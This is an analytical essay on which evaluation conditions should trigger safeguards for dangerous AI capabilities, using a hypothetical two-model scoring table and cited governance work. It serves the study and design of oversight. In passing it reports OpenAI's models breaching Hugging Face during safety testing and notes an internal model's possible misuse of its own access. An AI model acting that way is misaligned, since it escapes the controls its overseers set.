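Suppose a policy requires strong safeguards for any model that scores 70 or more on a test of dangerous capability. Evaluators test two models under four conditions. The standard condition uses the same simple scaffold and token budget for every company's model. The product condition uses the agent the developer sells. In the other two, a skilled team builds the best setup it can, spending up to $100 per task in one and up to $10,000 per task in the other.

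| Condition | Model A | Model B | Models at 70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 64 | 58 | None |
| Product as sold | 72 | 60 | A |
| Strong elicitation, $100 a task | 74 | 69 | A |
| Strong elicitation, $10,000 a task | 76 | 85 | A and B |

A leads under the first three conditions, and B leads by 9 points under the last. Chance errors are ignored except where they matter to a rule.

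### One standard condition for every model

A regulator that tests every model in the same way can defend its decisions more easily. *We need a science of evals* raises the prospect of laws that tie risk thresholds to particular tests. A company that stands to lose a lot of money by not releasing a model might then challenge the result in court, and the paper argues that current tests could not withstand that scrutiny, partly because scores depend on the prompt. If the condition were fixed, the company could at least not complain that the tester had picked an unfavourable prompt for its model.

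Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model could lead testers to tune it to the benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also accept a locked scaffold as one of two valid ways to compare models.

In the example, however, the standard test identifies neither dangerous model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that any standard scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. Testing every model the same way can also handicap a model in ways that are easy to miss. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the common one that most testers use for every model.

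A standard token budget also goes out of date. McFadyen and colleagues split the progress of newer models into solving more tasks, solving them more reliably and using fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in the analysis, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. A budget that suited one generation of models may therefore cut off the next partway through the harder tasks it can now solve.

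Defenders of a standard test can answer by lowering the threshold below 70 to add a safety margin. The threshold has to be 64 to catch A, a margin of 6 points, and 58 to catch B, a margin of 12. B, which needs the wider margin, is also the model that reaches 85 when someone spends enough.

A 12-point margin catches B only because B scores 58 on the standard test. The margin needed depends on how much a model can gain between that test and the condition the policy is meant to guard against, and B gains 27 points. Another model with the same gain would reach 70 from a standard score of 43, so reliably catching such models would take a 27-point margin, which would also flag many harmless ones. Published elicitation gaps run from about 2 to 45 points, so no single margin can reliably catch dangerous models without also flagging many harmless ones.

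The second method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept could help a regulator choose a margin. Evaluators run several models in several scaffolds, then publish how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the scaffolds and the interaction between them, and how many pairs of models change order. These results would also show how much each model gains from a better scaffold. The method is expensive because testing five models in four scaffolds takes twenty runs instead of five, but a public institute could do it once a year and let every company use the resulting margin.

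### The product as sold

Most people use models through products, so testing a product shows what users can do without special skill. Epoch AI recommends testing leading products such as Claude Code if the aim is to measure the limits of current AI. In the example, testing products identifies A, which the standard test missed.

Another question is who should be responsible when one company builds a product on another's model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, that a company whose product is much more capable than the model inside it is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk. It could run its own evaluations and add safeguards, as model developers do now. They expect few products to need this, because most do not push the limits of what AI can do, but they admit that the few that do are hard to find.

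A product's score is a poor guide to how its model could be misused. B scores 60 as sold, perhaps because its developer keeps the price down by limiting how long it works, but someone using the model through an API can choose another scaffold and pay for more tokens. The product may also refuse dangerous requests, in which case its score depends on how well the safeguards resist attack. Testing the product also sometimes adds little. METR, for example, found no significant advantage for Claude Code and Codex over its own scaffolds.

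The product score still helps decide how urgent a finding is. A crosses the threshold for any paying customer, while B crosses it only for someone with skill and money. A policy could require safeguards before A is sold, and restrict heavy use of B to customers whose identity the company has checked.

### What a realistic misuser could elicit

Goemans and colleagues propose asking what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do at its best. They consider its maximum capability increasingly hard to determine, because the search takes so much computing and so many experiments with scaffolds. Several company frameworks contain a version of the approach they propose.

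Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes an experiment that improved a hacking agent's performance on a set of security challenges by more than 40% over the baseline. This took eight hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip, and cost less than $36. If the percentage is relative to the baseline score, a 40% improvement would raise a score of 50 to 70. The researchers considered repeated attempts, longer runs, prompts revised after each failure, training on the agent's own successes, and changes to its way of working. Revising the prompts showed the highest potential for risk.

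It is hard to decide which attackers count as realistic. B falls one point below the threshold if evaluators assume an attacker with $100 to spend, but it is the more dangerous of the two models if they assume one with $10,000. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that developers can foresee everything that others will get from a model. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025.

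Every rule that relies on a test involves a choice like this, though, and here the choice is at least explicit. People who know how criminals and intelligence agencies work can dispute a stated budget, but few of them would notice a default setting in test software. Evaluators can also test for several attackers at once.

The number of tasks matters as much as the price of each. At $10,000 per working exploit, an attacker who needs only one pays $10,000, while one who wants a separate exploit for each of a thousand targets pays $10 million. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for GovAI, makes a similar point about stolen models. Someone who needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each.

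### The highest score under any condition tested

The argument for counting a model's highest score is that a low score may come from a bad setup, while a model that has solved the tasks without cheating can clearly solve them. In the example, both A and B are identified under this rule.

The post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* defends a closely related rule. OpenAI followed it in one case in 2025. GPT-5 was already close to the High threshold in biology, so the company also tested the "pro" version, which uses more computing power on each question to reason along several lines in parallel.

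One reader of the post objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because outsiders keep improving scaffolds and training the model for particular tasks. The respondent accepted the point about scaffolds but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. Testing every version the company already has would be a practical minimum.

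Taking the highest score also favours lucky results. Suppose a model's true score is 65 under each of ten conditions, and evaluators test each condition on a separate set of 100 tasks. At least one result would reach 70 more than 80% of the time. Evaluators can largely correct for this by repeating the best condition on fresh tasks, where the model would reach 70 only about one time in six.

The effect on incentives is harder to correct. A developer that stops testing at $100 a task never sees B's score of 85, while a more careful rival that keeps testing has to pay for safeguards. The rule must therefore require a minimum set of tests, for example with two very different scaffolds, a version trained not to refuse, and a series of budgets up to a stated limit.

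### A threshold stated at a given budget

A policy could set its threshold at a score of 70 achieved for no more than $100 a task, rather than at 70 alone. McFadyen and colleagues recommend a wide range of token budgets, which suits this rule because low budgets show what poorly funded misusers could do and high ones show what well-funded groups could do. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Brown likewise proposes judging models by curves of performance against compute and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. Ord suggests in a GovAI report that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume large budgets for running the model. He thinks the EU's AI Act would permit this but California's SB 53 would not.

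A curve of scores against spending gives much more warning than a single score. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds 1 point to A's score and 8 to B's. B then reaches 70 at about $133 a task and overtakes A at about $520. A tester who saw only B's 69 at $100 might regard it as a narrow but genuine pass, even though about $33 more a task would have reversed the finding.

McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget, convert it to points per tenfold increase, and treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. A policy could require testers either to keep raising the budget until growth is that weak or to treat the score as provisional. A poor scaffold or a cap on turns can also flatten the curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit.

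Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay that preceded the GovAI report, objects to thresholds that combine training compute with the compute used to run a model. He argues that training-compute thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas a combined threshold depends on how people use the model. The objection is strong against that proposal, because a developer cannot know before release how much compute its customers will use. It is much weaker against a capability test with a fixed budget, because whether B can score 70 for $100 a task depends on the model and the available scaffolds, not on whether any customer spends that much.

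Falling prices are a more serious problem for this rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall about tenfold a year. At that rate, what costs $133 today will cost $100 in six or seven weeks, and B's score of 85 will cost $100 a task in two years.

Evaluators can allow for this by testing with a larger budget than the attacker has today. If a decision has to hold for a year and the attacker can spend $100 a task, the test should allow about $1,000. On the assumed curves, B would score 77 and A 75, so both would need safeguards.

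### Training compute as a backstop

A rule based on training compute avoids the need to choose a test condition. Ord concludes in a GovAI report that inference scaling, which means using more compute when running a model to improve its answers, complicates compute thresholds but doesn't make them useless. The most capable models will probably still be ones trained with a great deal of compute, and they also benefit from longer reasoning. Ansari (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Training* that compute thresholds are useful for a first selection but insufficient by themselves.

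The main objection is that running a small model for longer can substitute for training a large one. Ord's earlier essay gives a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in running compute

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would perform like one trained with about 10^27, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same formula, it would need only about 27 times the usual running compute to match a model trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25. The formula holds only up to a point, because many methods stop helping after running compute has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold. Ord also notes that companies are quickly finding better methods.

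Citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari writes that a developer can also get around the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, or enlarging a model it has already trained. Ord considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to reason at length, but warns that this would make the rule less clear, when clarity is its main attraction. Since leading models now generally reason at length, the lower threshold would probably become the one that applies in practice.

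Suppose A took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and B, a smaller model that reasons for longer, took 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would cover A but not B. The EU's threshold would cover both, along with many models that pose no comparable danger. Training compute is therefore better for deciding which models need testing than which need safeguards.

### Missed dangers and needless safeguards

The choice between these rules depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. If missing a dangerous model causes harm *L* on average and restricting a harmless one causes harm *S*, a developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds *S*/(*S* + *L*). If *L* is 20 times *S*, this threshold is about 5%.

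The same reasoning applies to safety margins. Suppose ten models score between 58 and 69 on the standard test, and only A and B could reach 70 if a realistic attacker used them. Four of the ten, including A, score 64 or more. A 6-point margin lowers the trigger to 64, which covers A and three harmless models. A 12-point margin lowers it to 58, which covers A, B and eight harmless models. The wider margin therefore catches one more dangerous model but adds five false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model does more than five times as much harm as imposing needless safeguards on a harmless one.

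For catastrophic risks, the expected harm from too few safeguards probably outweighs the burden of needless ones, even after allowing for the chance that nobody misuses the model. But needless monitoring adds to the computing cost of running a model, and needless refusals hinder people who defend computer systems, as Astra's exploit-writing results showed.

A false alarm is much less of a burden if the developer responds with a better test before adding safeguards. Testing B on 200 tasks would cost up to $20,000 with a budget of $100 a task and up to $2 million with $10,000. Testing it on 20 tasks at the higher budget would cost up to $200,000. A score of 85 on those 20 tasks would have a standard error of about 8 points, so B would be almost two standard errors above the threshold. That is enough to justify temporary precautions while the developer tests further.

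### Open-weight models

The case for caution is stronger when a developer plans to release a model's weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards. Delaying a release harms researchers and small companies, but the developer can end the delay at any time.

The product rule means little for these models because users choose their own scaffolds. Users can also fine-tune the models to remove their refusals. Ansari notes that fine-tuning defeats controls built into the model, though controls on an outside platform may survive. The test should therefore use a fine-tuned version and count the highest confirmed score.

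It should also look further ahead. If prices fall tenfold a year and people keep using the weights for three years, someone who can spend $100 a task will by the end be able to buy what costs $100,000 today. Few developers could test at that level, so most would have to extrapolate the curve beyond the budgets they had tested. Goemans and colleagues consider such forecasts promising for larger token budgets but less reliable for new scaffolds.

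Ord points out that high running costs could make open models less attractive, and so less dangerous, because the user has to pay for the computing. These costs would probably do more to limit large-scale misuse than to stop an attacker who needs only a few successes. Extra computing can also narrow the gap between open and closed models. Goemans and colleagues report that the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

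### Models used only inside a company

A model used only inside the company has no product version to test, but it may run under the most powerful conditions. Staff can give it the best scaffold, remove its refusals and let it run for days. The danger comes less from misuse by outside users than from thieves, staff and the model's own use of its access. An AI company may routinely spend $10,000 on a task in its own research, so B's score of 85 is the relevant one.

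Outsiders may also be unaware that such a model exists. Ord warns in a GovAI report that companies could use models run at high budgets to train better ones, and make large advances without anyone else knowing. He reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only once a model is on the EU market. Ansari cites Pistillo's analysis, which finds that the AI Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions, although it remains unclear how its duties would work in practice. If Ord is right, an obligation that begins at release would come too late for the models most likely to be run at high budgets.

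The test itself can be dangerous. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing. A company should therefore start with small budgets and strengthen its isolation before each increase. If it chose the isolation for B based on B's score of 58 in the standard test, it might be running a far more capable system than it had prepared for once the budget reached $10,000 a task.

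### Gaming, cost and comparison between firms

A developer that wants to avoid an obligation can exploit each rule in a different way.

| Rule | How a developer could avoid the obligation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard condition | Train the model only in its own scaffold, so that it does badly in the standard one | Add a second scaffold that developers do not know in advance |
| Product as sold | Launch a limited product and add tools later | Retest after major changes |
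| Realistic misuser | Assume a weak attacker | Have government experts set the attacker's skill and budget |
| Highest score | Test few conditions | Require a minimum set |
| Stated budget | Raise the price, so that $100 buys fewer tokens | Measure the computing used at a common price |
| Training compute | Stay just below the threshold or build on existing models | Let regulators also designate models by capability |

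If B's developer doubled its price, $100 would buy half as many tokens, and on the assumed curve B's score would fall by about 2.4 points, from 69 to 66.6. The model would look safer, but an attacker who had stolen the weights could do as much as before.

Elaborate tests are hardest on small developers. A $2 million test is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could exceed a start-up's whole budget. Such tests also strain outside evaluators. Axios reports that computing costs are soaring and that some testers get far less time with models before release than they used to. A threshold based on training compute can spare most small companies the expensive tests. For the rest, a public institute could run the standard test on every model and help pay for high-budget tests of those whose scores come close to the threshold.

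Tests designed around a particular attacker also make firms harder to compare. If one company reports 74 and another 69, the first may just have put more effort into elicitation. Publishing a score from a standard condition beside the main result would give outsiders a common reference point, even if another condition determines which obligations apply.

### When a new scaffold should force a retest

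Goemans and colleagues propose that developers reassess released models when new ways of improving them appear. They suggest monitoring agent leaderboards, GitHub, research papers and social media, and sharing intelligence about attackers with other organisations. They do not specify how large an improvement should trigger a retest. Retesting after every new scaffold would be impossible, and a duty to retest "as needed" lets the company that would pay for the test decide whether to run it.

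The gain that triggers a retest could instead depend on how far the model is from the threshold. One workable rule would require a retest when a new scaffold raises a similar model's score on related tasks by at least half the remaining distance. A model at 40 would need a retest after a reported gain of 15 points, while B, at 69 in the $100 test, would need one after almost any gain. Half is a reasonable starting point because some models gain much more than others from the same improvement. For example, B gains 27 points between the standard test and the $10,000 condition, while A gains 12.

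The first check could be small, with 20 or 30 tasks and a deadline of a few weeks, followed by a full test if the score rises noticeably. Price cuts should count as well. If a curve shows that B reaches 70 at $133 a task, its developer knows how large a price cut would put that score within reach of an attacker who can spend $100 a task, and can prepare safeguards before then. A regular retest, perhaps every six months, would still be necessary because attackers rarely publish their scaffolds.

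The model's developer should usually run the test, even when someone else built the scaffold, because only the developer has the version with the fewest refusals. For an open-weight model, public institutes could also run it.

If a retest shows that a closed model has crossed the threshold, its developer can limit each customer's computing or investigate suspicious use. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, so that a sudden rise in a customer's computing together with apparently dangerous content would justify a closer look. Privacy law and the cost of monitoring could make this difficult. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for overseeing model use already have a technical basis in commercial services, but rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. For an open-weight model, a retest can only give defenders time to fix vulnerable systems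 or strengthen other protections before attackers adopt the new scaffold.
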